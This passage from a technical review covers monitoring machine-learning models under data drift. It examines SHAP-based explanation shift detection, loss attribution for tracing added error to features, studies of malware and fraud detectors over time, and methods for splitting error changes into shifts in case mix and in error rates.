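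Comparing periods that are different lengths of time apart can also help separate real change from refitting noise. *Intelligent Embedding Pruning for Large-Scale Recommendation Models* (2026) measured how the 100 most important features changed when three recommendation models were retrained. The Spearman correlation was 0.85 to 0.92 after one month and 0.67 to 0.81 after two. If each model was trained from scratch on a similar amount of data, refitting noise alone would give about the same correlation at both intervals, so the decline would point to a real change.

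This reasoning fails if noise builds up from one round to the next. *The Attribution Impossibility* includes a simulation of 50 rounds of retraining on artificial data with highly correlated features and 5% more random noise in each round. The rank correlation with the original model fell to 0.65 by round 10 and 0.18 by round 31, then recovered to 0.42 by round 50.

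## Whether changed explanations signal worse performance

A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and until then it can't calculate its risk model's AUROC on the newest loans. Calculating SHAP values doesn't require outcomes, so a developer can do it as soon as the model makes its predictions. Duckworth and colleagues proposed using changes in SHAP values as an early warning, which would work if the changes reliably came before a fall in performance.

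Changes in SHAP values cannot reveal a drop in performance caused by pure concept shift, because such a shift leaves a fixed model's SHAP values unchanged. When the features change too, it is unclear how well changes in SHAP values signal worse performance.

### The Explanation Shift Detector

Carlos Mougan and colleagues developed the best-known method for finding explanation shift, meaning a difference between the distributions of a fixed model's SHAP values in two windows. Mougan's 2025 thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, contains the latest version, which works as follows:

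1. Train the model on old data, and set some old cases aside.
2. Calculate SHAP values for the old cases set aside and for the new cases, using the same model.
3. Label each case's SHAP values 0 if the case is old and 1 if it is new.
4. On half of these cases, train a second classifier, often a logistic regression, to predict the label from the SHAP values.
5. Measure that classifier's AUROC on the other half.

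An AUROC near 0.5 means that the classifier distinguishes old explanations from new ones no better than chance. The old cases must be held out from the predictive model's training, because a model may fit its training cases unusually closely, and this alone could make their explanations differ.

The second classifier's coefficients show which features' SHAP values separate the windows. To judge whether a coefficient is unusual, the thesis compares its values across 1,000 resamples of the new data with those across 1,000 resamples of the old data.

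The same change in the data can produce different AUROCs, depending on the types of model and second classifier. In one experiment, half of the new cases came from an ethnic group that was absent from the training data, and the AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.63 across these types. A hospital therefore cannot reuse an alarm threshold set for another hospital's model.

Statistical significance is also a poor threshold. In a related experiment, the thesis used the same kind of classifier to compare social groups instead of windows. Randomly assigned groups gave an AUROC of 0.501 (95% interval 0.494 to 0.507), close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The samples were so large that even an AUROC of 0.52 would be significant, though the two sets of explanations would overlap almost completely.

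### What the proof guarantees

If two cases have different predictions, at least one feature must have a different SHAP value, because each prediction equals the same average prediction plus the sum of that case's SHAP values.

The argument extends from two cases to two windows. If the SHAP values have the same joint distribution in both windows, their sums have the same distribution, and so do the predictions. Any change in the distribution of predictions therefore implies explanation shift.

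The converse is false. In a counterexample from the thesis, the model is f(x) = x₁ + x₂. In the old window, x₁ is uniform between 0 and 1 and x₂ is uniform between 1 and 2. In the new window, the two features swap ranges:

| | Old window | New window |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| x₂ | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| SHAP value of x₁ | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| SHAP value of x₂ | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1.5 to −0.5 |
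| Prediction | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |

The predictions range from 1 to 3 and follow a triangular distribution, with values near 2 the most common, because the features are independent. The thesis describes the distribution as uniform, which is incorrect, but the counterexample still works because the distribution is the same in both windows.

The outcome is also x₁ + x₂ plus random noise in both windows, so the model is equally accurate in both. But the old and new SHAP values do not overlap, and the detector's AUROC would be 1, the highest possible value. A developer who treated this as a warning of worse performance would be responding to a false alarm.

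The detector can also miss a change that the proof shows must exist. Suppose a model subtracts one yes-or-no feature from another, and each feature is "yes" for half the patients. In the old window, the two features always match, so every prediction is 0. In the new window, they always differ, so every prediction is 1 or −1. Yet each feature's SHAP values, taken alone, are still 0.5 for half the patients and −0.5 for the other half.

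The thesis uses this example to show that testing SHAP values one feature at a time is not enough. A logistic regression would also fail to separate the windows, with an AUROC of about 0.5, because it adds up separate contributions from each SHAP value. A decision tree could separate them perfectly. The proof applies to the explanations themselves, but the detector finds only the differences that its second classifier can represent.

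### The interaction experiment

Mougan and colleagues' best-known experiment changes the relationship between two features, x₁ and x₂. In the old window, the features are independent and normally distributed. In the new window, each keeps its distribution, but their correlation is 0.2. The outcome is x₁ × x₂ plus a little noise, and the model is a set of boosted decision trees.

The researchers drew 50,000 cases from each window and compared the samples with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The p-values for the two features were 0.33 and 0.60, so neither feature appeared to have changed, but the p-values for their SHAP values were both below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

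This shows that SHAP values can reveal a change that tests on single features miss, but not that SHAP values are necessary. The average of x₁ × x₂ equals the correlation between the two features, so the average prediction rises from about 0 to about 0.2. Comparing the predictions or calculating the correlation would also reveal the change.

A longer version of the experiment, with a third feature added, supports this. The thesis raised the correlation between x₁ and x₂ step by step and measured how closely each method's output followed it. The Explanation Shift Detector's output had a correlation of 0.99 with the true value, but a simple distance between the distributions of predictions did almost as well, at 0.97. The figure for a classifier trained on the features was only 0.18. If that classifier was a logistic regression, like the detector's, it could not have represented a change in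 the relation between two features.

The experiment also provides little evidence about accuracy, because the outcome depends on the features in the same way in both windows. A model that has learned this relation well should predict about equally well in both.

### Which results depend on the kind of SHAP value

SHAP values require an expected prediction when only some features are known, which is commonly calculated in two ways. Interventional SHAP fills in the unknown features from the reference group, ignoring the known ones. Observational SHAP fills them in with values that are likely given the known ones. If a patient is 80, for example, the observational version uses a higher chance of arrival by ambulance.

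The proof holds for both versions, because both are additive. The result for x₁ × x₂ should also hold for both, since the old features are independent and the two versions then agree. But *Explanation Shift* makes a similar claim for a linear model, ax₁ + bx₂, and that claim needs the observational version. For features with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation r, the observational SHAP value of x₁ is

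φ₁ = ax₁ + (r/2)(bx₁ − ax₂)

This value changes when r goes from 0 to 0.2, but only if the developer recalculates it with the new window's correlation. The interventional value is ax₁ whatever the correlation, and its distribution stays the same, as it should, because the fixed model still uses x₁ in the same way.

The choice also affects an advantage of SHAP over monitoring the features directly. If a model does not use a feature, a change in that feature cannot affect its predictions, and interventional SHAP gives the feature a value of 0 in every window. Observational SHAP can give the feature a nonzero value if it is correlated with one the model uses. So for a linear model, no single version has both claimed benefits. A developer who wants to know what the model does with new data should use the interventional version with a fixed reference group, and check correlations between features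 separately.

### Narrower claims in later versions

The 2022 workshop version of *Explanation Shift* concluded that changes in SHAP values could indicate falling performance better than changes in the features or predictions could, but none of its experiments measured performance. Its example of detecting concept shift relied on refitting the model to new outcomes, which a monitoring team would not yet have.

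The 2023 version of *Explanation Shift* instead presented the method as a way to detect changes in a model's behaviour, and acknowledged that it cannot predict a fall in performance. The thesis says the same, and also shows that the method does not consistently outperform simpler ones. When the researchers gradually added people from an unseen ethnic group to the new data, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the features tracked the group's share slightly better than the detector did (correlations of 0.99 and 0.98).

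Mougan tested the detector on American census data that included a real change over time, training models on Californians surveyed in 2014 and running the detector on every state's 2018 data. In one comparison, explanations for Californians in 2018 were closest to the 2014 baseline, and those for people in Puerto Rico differed most, with place of birth contributing most to the difference. The change in location affected the explanations more than the four-year gap did. Without outcomes, however, the detector could not show whether the model was less accurate in Puerto Rico.

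### Stable rankings while accuracy falls

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, looked for the opposite failure, in which performance falls but explanations stay stable. They trained random forests and XGBoost models on five datasets, changed the test data without retraining, and compared the most important features before and after the change. They measured importance with mean absolute Tree SHAP values.

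Most of the changes were artificial. The researchers either added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the features, or multiplied each feature by a random factor between 1.5 and 3.5 and shifted it up or down. For the one natural change, they trained on American household spending surveys from 2017–2019 and tested on the survey from 2020, the first year of the pandemic. The table gives some of the results, including how many of the top five features stayed in the top five and how many kept their exact rank.

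| Data and change | Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | Still in top five | Same rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending survey, 2020 (natural) | Random forest | 0.859 | 0.845 | 5 | 5 |
| Spending survey, 2020 (natural) | XGBoost | 0.856 | 0.829 | 4 | 2 |
| Spending survey, rescaled | XGBoost | 0.854 | 0.795 | 5 | 5 |
| Simulated data, noise | Random forest | 0.947 | 0.846 | 5 | 5 |
| Simulated data, noise | XGBoost | 0.960 | 0.840 | 4 | 4 |
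| Simulated data, rescaled | XGBoost | 0.960 | 0.926 | 2 | 2 |

The feature ranking most clearly failed to signal worse performance for the random forest on simulated data with added noise, where AUROC fell by 10 points but the top five features stayed in the same order. For XGBoost on simulated data, noise lowered AUROC by 12 points and left four of the top five features in place, while rescaling lowered it by only 3 points and replaced three of the five. A developer who judged the damage by the change in the ranking would have wrongly concluded that rescaling did more harm than noise.

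The results for the natural change are milder. XGBoost lost more AUROC than the random forest in 2020 (2.7 points against 1.4), and its feature ranking also changed more. This fits the idea that changed explanations accompany worse performance, but two models tested on one year are far too little evidence to confirm it. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these losses.

The artificial noise is also a special case. Zafar and colleagues call it covariate drift, but they changed the recorded features and left the outcomes alone. This also changes the relation between features and outcomes, as with the thermometer that starts to read high. If all the features become noisier together, the order of their average SHAP values may hardly change, even though many individual predictions are wrong.

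A ranking of the top five features also discards most of the information in SHAP values. In one of the paper's examples, the researchers trained a random forest on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether American defendants will reoffend, and disturbed the features for age and race. In the stronger version of this test, the false positive rate rose from 38% to 70% in the group the paper calls protected and from 10% to 36% in the group it calls privileged. Accuracy fell by only about 4 points in each group. Age was not among the top five SHAP features before or after the disturbance.

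The model and the people stayed the same while false positives in the protected group nearly doubled, so many predictions must have changed. By the proof above, their SHAP values must have changed too. Zafar and colleagues present the failure to detect this change as a limitation of local explanation methods such as Tree SHAP, but only the list of top features concealed it. Counting how many people the model flagged would probably have revealed the problem without any explanations or outcomes.

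The researchers' remedy is FMMO, a monitoring framework that combines four checks:

- the ranking of the top SHAP features;
- a simple decision tree that imitates the model, fitted again for each dataset;
- a test for changes in the joint distribution of the features;
- an estimate of performance based on the model's own predicted probabilities.

FMMO raises an alert if any one of its checks does. It raised one in all 22 tests, including a test on German credit data in which the random forest's AUROC stayed at 0.757. The tree that imitates the random forest was especially sensitive. With noise added to the spending survey, only two of the tree's top five features stayed the same, although the forest's AUROC fell by just 0.01. Because the researchers refitted the tree each time, some of the difference may come from the refitting itself.

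A system that always raised an alert would have produced the same 22 results, so the researchers would need to run FMMO on windows without drift to judge it. They acknowledge that they focused on catching true cases and that further tests are needed to measure false alarms.

### Explanation fidelity over time

A stable explanation can also describe the model poorly. Fidelity, or faithfulness, is how well an explanation identifies the features that drive the model's output. Researchers often measure it by altering the features an explanation ranks highest and seeing how much the output changes.

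In an early study, *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022) tested how faithfully explanations reflect a model's reasoning on texts from a different period than its training data. They compared eight explanation methods on six text classification tasks. Faithfulness rose with some methods and fell with others. A method based on attention, the weights that a language model gives to different words, was the most consistent across datasets. A result from a single explanation method is therefore a weak basis for general claims about drift.

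Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, studied one method in detail on card transactions. The detector was an isolation forest, which builds trees by splitting the data at random and treats a transaction as suspicious if few splits separate it from the rest. It does not train on fraud labels. The explanations came from ExIFFI, which credits each feature for the splits that isolated the transaction.

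Ozechi trained a forest on the earliest 60% of the transactions and divided the rest into four equal windows, each with 59,054 transactions. To measure fidelity, he replaced the five features that ExIFFI ranked highest with their median values from the training period and calculated the relative change in the forest's score:

fidelity = |new score − original score| / |original score|

The measure identifies influential features. Replacing the highest-ranked feature changed the score about 24 times as much as replacing a random one. Between the first and last windows, the fixed forest's average fidelity fell 9.1%, from 0.0349 to 0.0317.

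This does not show that the explanations became less accurate. Over the same period, importance spread more evenly across the 376 features, and the top five features' share fell from about 18% to 17%. When importance is more spread out, replacing any five features should change the score less, even if the explanation ranks the features perfectly. Ozechi could separate the two effects by comparing ExIFFI's five features with the five that change the score most when replaced.

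The age of the model does not seem to be the cause either. Ozechi trained four more forests, one on each of the later windows, and applied every forest to all four windows. The forest trained on the last window also had lower fidelity there (0.0289) than on the first (0.0306), so something about the later transactions lowered fidelity even for a model trained on them.

Old explanations described newer models less well. Ozechi retrained the forest on all the data up to each window, then replaced the features that the original forest's explanations ranked highest. This changed the score 72% to 77% as much as replacing the features ranked highest by the new forest's own explanations. The ratio was already 75% in the first window and did not decline steadily afterwards. Part of the gap may be ordinary variation between forests, which comparing two forests trained on the same transactions would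 measure. Either way, an organisation that must justify its decisions should produce new explanations whenever it updates the model.

### A fraud detector that declined without detected concept shift

Ozechi concludes from two tests that the drift in these data was covariate shift without concept shift. In the first, a random forest trained on fraud labels kept its AUROC in all four later windows. The second used a classifier to distinguish transactions in the training period from those in a later window. It was right 68% to 70% of the time, and giving it the fraud labels made no significant difference.

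Yet the isolation forests' PR-AUC, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, fell by 45–49% from the first window to the last. The fraud rate also fell, from 4.32% to 3.75%, but that would lower a random detector's PR-AUC by only 13%. This label shift therefore explains at most a small part of the decline.

Both findings can be true because an isolation forest measures how unusual a transaction is, not how likely it is to be fraudulent. If honest customers start shopping in more varied ways, their transactions look more unusual and fraud stands out less, even if the chance of fraud for any given transaction stays the same. A model trained on fraud labels might be unaffected. The forest trained on the last window also performed much worse on that window than on the first, which suggests that fraud had become harder to find by looking for unusual transactions, not that the original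 forest was out of date.

But the tests do not rule out concept shift. Fraud makes up only about 4% of transactions, so even if the labels had allowed the classifier to date every fraudulent transaction correctly, its accuracy would have risen by little more than one percentage point. The random forest's result is also hard to compare with the others, because Ozechi reports its AUROC but not its PR-AUC. When outcomes are rare, PR-AUC can fall substantially while AUROC hardly changes. Reporting both measures for both kinds of model would show how much of the contradiction is real.

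In this study, detection and fidelity declined together, so it is not an example of explanations failing unnoticed while performance held steady. In relative terms, detection fell about five times as much as fidelity, so anyone with fraud labels would have seen the problem in the PR-AUC first.

### Do rule changes come before a loss of accuracy?

In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026) tested the proposed warning more directly by correlating changes in a model's rules with the next change in its accuracy. They used malicious Windows programs from six families of related malware. Every two months, they trained a small decision tree with ten features and at most six levels of splits.

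Each path through such a tree is a rule, for example "if feature A is above 3 and feature B is below 5, the program belongs to this family". To measure a feature's importance, the researchers took the share of each rule's conditions that involve the feature and added up these shares over all the rules. They then measured how similar each tree's importances were to the previous tree's and correlated that similarity with the change in accuracy in the following window.

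When the trees were used to distinguish one malware family from another, the average rank correlation was 0.42. It was positive for all six families, ranging from 0.09 to 0.81, so accuracy tended to hold up better after the rules had stayed similar. A rival method, which monitors how many programs look unlike the training data, averaged 0.23.

Changed explanations were an unreliable warning of worse performance when the trees distinguished malware from harmless programs, which is the more common task. With two-month windows, the strongest average correlation was only 0.22 in size, and the direction varied by malware family. For one measure of change in feature importance, the correlation was 0.80 in one family and −0.85 in another. With two-week windows, the strongest average correlation was 0.11.

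Even the better result is tentative. Two-month windows give few comparisons for each family. With six comparisons, for example, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. Kalný and colleagues also highlighted the strongest of several measures in several set-ups, which tends to exaggerate the relation. A fairer test would be to choose the measure in advance and apply it to other families.

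The method also has a narrower use than SHAP monitoring. Refitting the trees meant that the rules could reflect concept shift, but it required up-to-date labels for every window. An organisation with those labels can already measure its current performance, so changed rules are useful only if they improve its forecast of the next window.

### False alarms, missed failures and useful warnings

Changed explanations give a false alarm when new cases differ from old ones but the model still predicts them correctly. If more elderly patients arrive, an admission model's SHAP values will change, but the model may remain just as accurate if it has learned the right risk for every age. Offsetting changes, as in the x₁ + x₂ example, also cause false alarms. Large windows make false alarms more common because even tiny differences become statistically significant.

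They miss failures when the outcome changes but the cases do not, as with the closed short-stay ward. They can also miss failures when the summary is too coarse, as with FMMO's lists of five features, or when the second classifier is too simple to detect the difference.

Changed explanations help most when outcomes arrive late and the fault is in the features. In the earlier example of new software that leaves the means of arrival blank, a check on the predictions may show that the model is flagging fewer people, but not why. The SHAP values for means of arrival will change on the first day, and the Explanation Shift Detector's coefficients should identify that feature. Staff can then inspect the records without waiting for outcomes. Once outcomes arrive, loss attribution can show whether the feature also added to the model's error.

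Before relying on such alarms, a developer can test them on past windows with known outcomes. In an invented example, a model's performance fell in 8 of 40 past months. The SHAP alarm went off in 6 of those 8 months (75%) and in 12 of the other 32. Only 6 of its 18 alarms (33%) therefore coincided with a fall, compared with the 20% expected from picking months at random. The developer should run the same test on a simpler alarm based on the predictions alone. If that alarm does as well, the SHAP values are more useful for investigating a change than for detecting it.

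## Tracing added error to features and kinds of change

Once outcomes are known, a developer can measure how much a model's error has risen. To decide what to repair, the developer also needs to know where the extra error came from. A few features may have stopped helping the model, the mix of cases may have changed, or cases similar to earlier ones may now have different outcomes.

### Dividing error among the features

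The loss of a prediction is a number for how wrong it was, such as the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Loss attribution divides this number among the features with the same Shapley formula that SHAP uses for predictions, except that v(S) now stands for the expected loss when only the features in S are known. For every case,

loss = baseline loss + ψ₁ + ψ₂ + … + ψ_d

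where ψ_j is the loss attribution of feature j. The baseline is the average loss the model would have had if it had used the features of the reference cases instead of this case's own. A negative attribution means that the feature made the prediction better, and a positive one means that it made the prediction worse.

The earlier patient's predicted chance of admission is 30% with no features known, 40% with age alone, 35% with breathing rate alone and 65% with both. This example uses only one reference patient, whose prediction is 30%, to keep the arithmetic short.

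| | If admitted | If sent home |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline loss | 0.4900 | 0.0900 |
| Loss attribution of age | −0.2150 | +0.1850 |
| Loss attribution of breathing rate | −0.1525 | +0.1475 |
| Loss of the 65% prediction | 0.1225 | 0.4225 |

The SHAP values of the prediction are 20 and 15 points in both columns. The loss attributions have opposite signs, because raising the prediction was right in one case and wrong in the other. A developer therefore needs to know the outcome to calculate the loss attributions.

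Loss attribution uses outcomes, so it can reveal concept shift. In the earlier example, doctors admitted 80% of ambulance patients in spring and 50% in autumn, but the fixed model's SHAP values stayed the same. The model's average squared error rose from 0.118 to 0.190. The average loss attribution of ambulance arrival rose from −0.235 to −0.134, so the feature still reduced the error in autumn, but by much less than in spring.

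That attribution rose by 0.101, but the error rose by only 0.072 because the baseline fell by 0.029 as admissions became rarer. A developer comparing two windows should report the baseline too, or the changes in attribution will not add up to the change in error.

### Three faults in a model of operating room times

*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) introduced a fast way to calculate loss attributions for tree ensembles. Loss is not a linear function of the prediction, so a developer cannot directly convert the prediction's SHAP values into loss attributions. The algorithm instead compares each case with one reference case at a time, treating the features as independent, and averages the results. The researchers used 200 reference cases.

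They tested it on a model that predicts how long a patient will spend in the operating room, which helps hospitals schedule surgery. The data covered 147,000 procedures from June 2012 to May 2016, with 2,185 features such as diagnoses, procedure types, locations and words from medical notes. They trained boosted trees on the first year and ran the model unchanged on the next three, tracking the loss attributions of individual features.

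The researchers introduced one fault deliberately, swapping the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 in the last third of the data to imitate a software error. The swap did not visibly change the model's overall error, but the loss attribution of the room 6 feature changed abruptly where the swap began.

They had not known about the other two problems. Soon after the simulated deployment started, the loss attribution of general anaesthesia briefly jumped because a temporary fault in the configuration of the electronic records affected a subset of procedures. The third problem developed slowly. A feature for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, lowered the model's error during training and early deployment, but then became less useful and eventually made predictions worse. New technology and staffing had changed how long ablation, a treatment for the condition, took.

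In the atrial fibrillation example, the attribution identified the feature, but the researchers had to examine the procedures to learn that ablation times had changed. The trend was unlikely to be due to chance, since its p-value was 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ and a Bonferroni correction for 2,185 features would require a p-value below about 2 × 10⁻⁵. However, three successful examples don't show how often a hospital monitoring thousands of such plots would investigate a meaningless jump.

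### Removing drifting features from a student model

A natural response to a feature that has become harmful is to remove it. Kustitskaya, Esin and Noskov (2025), in *Model Drift in Deployed Machine Learning Models for Predicting Learning Success*, tried this at Siberian Federal University, where the Pythia service warns staff about students likely to fail at least one course in the current semester. They chose loss attribution partly because it can detect when two categories have been swapped, a change that hardly affects the feature's distribution if the categories are about equally common.

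One of Pythia's models uses weekly data from the university's online course platform, including clicks, grades and the number of courses. The researchers trained separate versions for the autumn and spring semesters of 2022. In cross-validation, both versions caught more than 99% of the students who went on to fail a course. On new data, recall was 58% in autumn 2023, 69% in autumn 2024 and 74% in spring 2023.

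To find the features responsible, the team compared each feature's average loss attribution in the training data with its average in the new data. Because the samples were large, they also calculated Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual values. They counted a difference as drift only if it was statistically significant and d was large enough to matter, and they called values from 0.2 to 0.5 medium.

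For example, one feature averaged another model's forecasts for the student's courses. In week 14 of the spring semester, its average loss attribution rose from −0.05 in 2022 to 0.01 in 2023 (Cohen's d = 0.39), so it went from reducing the model's loss to slightly increasing it. Medium drift affected most features, 25 of 33 in the spring model and 28 of 35 in the autumn model.

The team tried three repairs, all with models retrained on the 2022 data:

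- making the model simpler and more cautious, to reduce overfitting;
- removing the features whose loss attributions had changed most;
- doing both.

Only the combination helped, and only slightly, although it cut each model to nine features. The researchers conclude that the gain was small for the effort and that the university might achieve more by making its online courses more consistent.

Overfitting may explain why the list of drifting features was so little use. The comparison used loss attributions from the model's own training data, where nearly every feature looks helpful if the model is overfitted. Comparing the new data with held-out cases from 2022 instead would have separated overfitting from drift.

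The 99% recall in cross-validation may also be inflated. Each student has a record for every week, all with the same outcome, and the procedure may have put some of a student's weeks in the training data and others in the test data.

The researchers used outcomes from 2023 to decide which features to remove, so the improvement on 2023 data may be partly an artefact of that choice, and only the 2024 data provide a clean test.

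Pythia's other model shows how averages over all students can hide poor performance for one group. The model uses students' backgrounds and past grades. Its accuracy declined only a little, and hardly any of its features showed even medium drift in their loss attributions. Yet in the autumn semesters its F-score was 16–20% lower for first-year students than for others, because new students have no university grades. Calculating loss attributions separately for first-year students would show how much the missing grades add to the model's error for them.

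Kustitskaya and colleagues also report that they found no clear relation between changes in SHAP values and changes in loss attributions.

### Weights and trends in linear malware detectors

For a linear model, a much simpler calculation can show which features are becoming less useful over time. *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) derives it for Drebin, a linear detector of malicious Android apps. Each feature is 1 if an app has a given characteristic and 0 otherwise. Drebin sums the weights w_j of the features that are present, adds a constant b, and flags the app if the total is at least 0.

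The average score of malicious apps at time t is therefore

average score(t) = b + Σ w_j × p_j(t)

where p_j(t) is the share of malicious apps that have feature j. The weights of a fixed model do not change, so only the shares can move the average. If a straight line fitted to p_j(t) has slope m_j, then

change in average score per month ≈ Σ w_j m_j = Σ δ_j

The quantity δ_j = w_j m_j is the feature's T-stability, short for temporal feature stability. A negative value means that the feature lowers the scores of malicious apps over time, bringing them closer to those of harmless ones.

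Here is an invented detector with two features:

| Feature | Weight | Share of malware at start | Share after 10 months | Trend per month | T-stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends text messages | 0.8 | 60% | 40% | −0.02 | −0.016 |
| Links to a popular website | −0.5 | 10% | 40% | +0.03 | −0.015 |

Malware authors are dropping a suspicious feature and adopting a harmless-looking one. The two changes lower the average score by almost equal amounts, for a total of 0.031 a month. An average that starts at 0.31 reaches the threshold after 10 months. T-stability is 0 both for a heavily weighted feature with no trend and for a rapidly changing feature with no weight in the model.

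Angioni and colleagues applied the measure to the apps that Pendlebury and colleagues collected for TESSERACT, training the detector on apps from 2014 and testing it on apps from 2015 and 2016. The average score of malicious apps fell below zero after 10 months, while the average for harmless apps hardly changed. Of the detector's 465,608 features, about 100 accounted for most of the decay, and the rest had T-stability values very close to zero.

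Two of the worst features, each with a T-stability of about −0.021, resemble those in the example. Links to Google's home page had a weight of −0.44 and were becoming more common in malware. An instruction that lets an app react when someone starts using the phone had a weight of 0.80 and was becoming rarer.

The researchers identified the unstable features from trends in the training apps, without using any data from the test years. The finding about 100 features is therefore a projection of trends from 2014, not a measurement of what lowered the detector's scores in 2015 and 2016. Recalculating the trends on the test apps would show how well the projection held.

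The team then retrained the detector with a limit on the size of the weights for the 100 most unstable features. The original detector caught 76.4% of malware at the start, 28.8% in month 16 and 45.3% in month 21. With a limit of 0.8, the detector caught 69.4% at the start, and this had fallen to 43.2% by month 22. With a limit of 0.2, it started below 70% and stayed mostly between 50% and 60% before dropping to 35.8% in month 22.

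Limiting the weights therefore slowed the detector's decay but lowered its early accuracy. At low false alarm rates, the original detector was better until about month 10, so it would still suit a team that retrains often.

The limits may not fully explain the slower decay. Only two of the paper's 20 unstable features originally had weights above 0.8, so the looser limit should have changed little, yet recall at the start fell by 7 points. The new detectors also used a different training algorithm, which may have spread the weights more evenly by itself. Running that algorithm without limits would separate the two effects.

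T-stability also describes average scores, not errors. Recall depends on how many malicious apps fall below the threshold, and that number can change while the average score stays the same. The measure does not cover false alarms unless the developer repeats the calculation for harmless apps, and it applies only to linear models.

### Features that lose their link to the outcome

Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, propose a test that works with any kind of model because it looks only at the data. For each feature, a Mann–Whitney test determines whether its values tend to be higher in malware (+1), higher in harmless programs (−1) or not significantly different (0). The researchers do this once for the training data and once for the next batch of programs. Their stability score is

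β = (features with the same non-zero sign in both − features whose sign changed) / all features

A change from +1 to 0 lowers the score as much as a change from +1 to −1. If 5 of 10 features keep their sign, 1 reverses, 2 lose a significant association and 2 never had one, the score is (5 − 3)/10 = 0.2.

Minnei and colleagues compared this stability score with F1 on 137,500 Android apps, split into ten quarterly batches, and 1.5 million Windows programs, split into monthly batches. Batches with a higher stability score tended to have a higher F1, with a correlation of 0.58 for Android and 0.72 for Windows. They note that batches with similar scores could still have quite different F1 values.

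These correlations combine results from four policies, ranging from never retraining to retraining on every new label. For Android, this gives 40 points from ten quarters, but all four policies were tested on the same programs each quarter, so the points are not independent and the reported p-values are probably too small. Retraining on recent labels also raises F1 and makes the training data more like the next batch. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect differences between policies, and it could be weaker for a single fixed model.

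Unlike T-stability, the score gives a feature that the model does not use the same weight as the model's most important feature, so it is better suited to describing how much the data have changed than to finding which features caused the added error.

*LAMDA*, a benchmark of about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, shows how hard it can be to trace such a decline using explanations of predictions. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on later years. These are the results for LightGBM, a boosted-tree method:

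| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

Almost all the added errors were missed malware. F1 fell especially sharply in 2017 and 2024, but part of that drop may be because malware made up a smaller share of the data in those years. The share of malware missed, which does not depend on that mix, shows that much of the decline was real.

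Haque and colleagues also calculated SHAP values for 100 apps a month and compared the 100 most important features in consecutive months. The Jaccard distance, the share of features across both lists that appear in only one of them, was close to 0.9 almost throughout, which means consecutive months shared only about 18 of their top 100 features. The researchers interpret this as strong drift in the explanations.

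Sampling noise could produce much of that distance. With 4,561 features and only 100 apps, many features near the bottom of the top 100 would probably change even between two samples from the same month. The distance also didn't track performance, staying near 0.9 as F1 fell and recovered. Its one sharp drop suggests unusually stable explanations, but it came around September 2017, during one of the worst years for detection. The developer would need loss attributions to learn which features led the detector to miss malware.

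### A change in mix or a change in error rates

Dividing added error among features does not show whether the cases changed or the model got worse at predicting the same kinds of case. For a rough answer, the developer can group the cases and compare each group's size and error rate over time.

In an invented example, a hospital's patients fall into two groups:

| | Old window | New window |
|---|---|---|
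| Share of patients in group A | 70% | 50% |
| Share of patients in group B | 30% | 50% |
| Error rate in group A | 10% | 10% |
| Error rate in group B | 20% | 30% |
| Total error | 13% | 20% |

Total error rose by 7 points, partly because the harder-to-predict group B grew, and partly because the model got worse at predicting that group. The share attributed to each cause depends on which is calculated first.

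If the mix changes first, total error becomes 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 15%, so the mix accounts for 2 points and the error rates for the other 5. If the error rates change first, total error becomes 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 30% = 16%, so the error rates account for 3 points and the mix for 4.

The two answers differ by 2 points because the changes reinforce each other. Group B's share grew by 20 percentage points while its error rate rose by 10, and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The Shapley method averages over both orders, so it assigns 3 points to the mix and 4 to the error rates.

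The average is a fair compromise, but a particular order may suit the decision better. The new mix would have added 2 points if the error rates had stayed the same, but returning to the old mix now, perhaps by sending some group B patients to another clinic, would remove 4 points.

A higher error rate within a group does not prove concept shift. If group B contains everyone over 65 and its members are now mostly over 80, the group's error rate may have risen even though the rate at each age is unchanged. Narrower groups reduce this problem, but they soon contain too few patients to give reliable error rates.

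### Comparing only the cases that both periods share

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid fixed groups by using all the features at once. Their method, DISDE, compares old and new error rates on a "shared" mix of cases, which gives most weight to feature values that are common in both windows. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of the feature values x in the old and new windows, the shared mix is proportional to

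p(x) q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

In the example above, this gives 61% of the weight to group A and 39% to group B. The method then moves from the old window to the new one in three steps:

| Mix of patients | Error rates | Total error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 13.0% | |
| Shared | Old | 13.9% | +0.9 |
| Shared | New | 17.8% | +3.9 |
| New | New | 20.0% | +2.2 |

The 0.9 points of added error come from familiar hard cases that became more common. The 3.9 points come from a changed relation between features and outcome, because the mix of cases stays the same in that step. The 2.2 points come from cases more typical of the new window than the old one. The two changes in mix add up to 3.1 points, close to the Shapley average of 3.

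With many features, the developer cannot calculate p(x) and q(x) directly, but a classifier can supply the weights:

1. Take old cases that the model did not train on, and new cases with known outcomes. Calculate the model's average loss on each set.
2. Train a second classifier to estimate, from the features alone, the probability π that a case is new.
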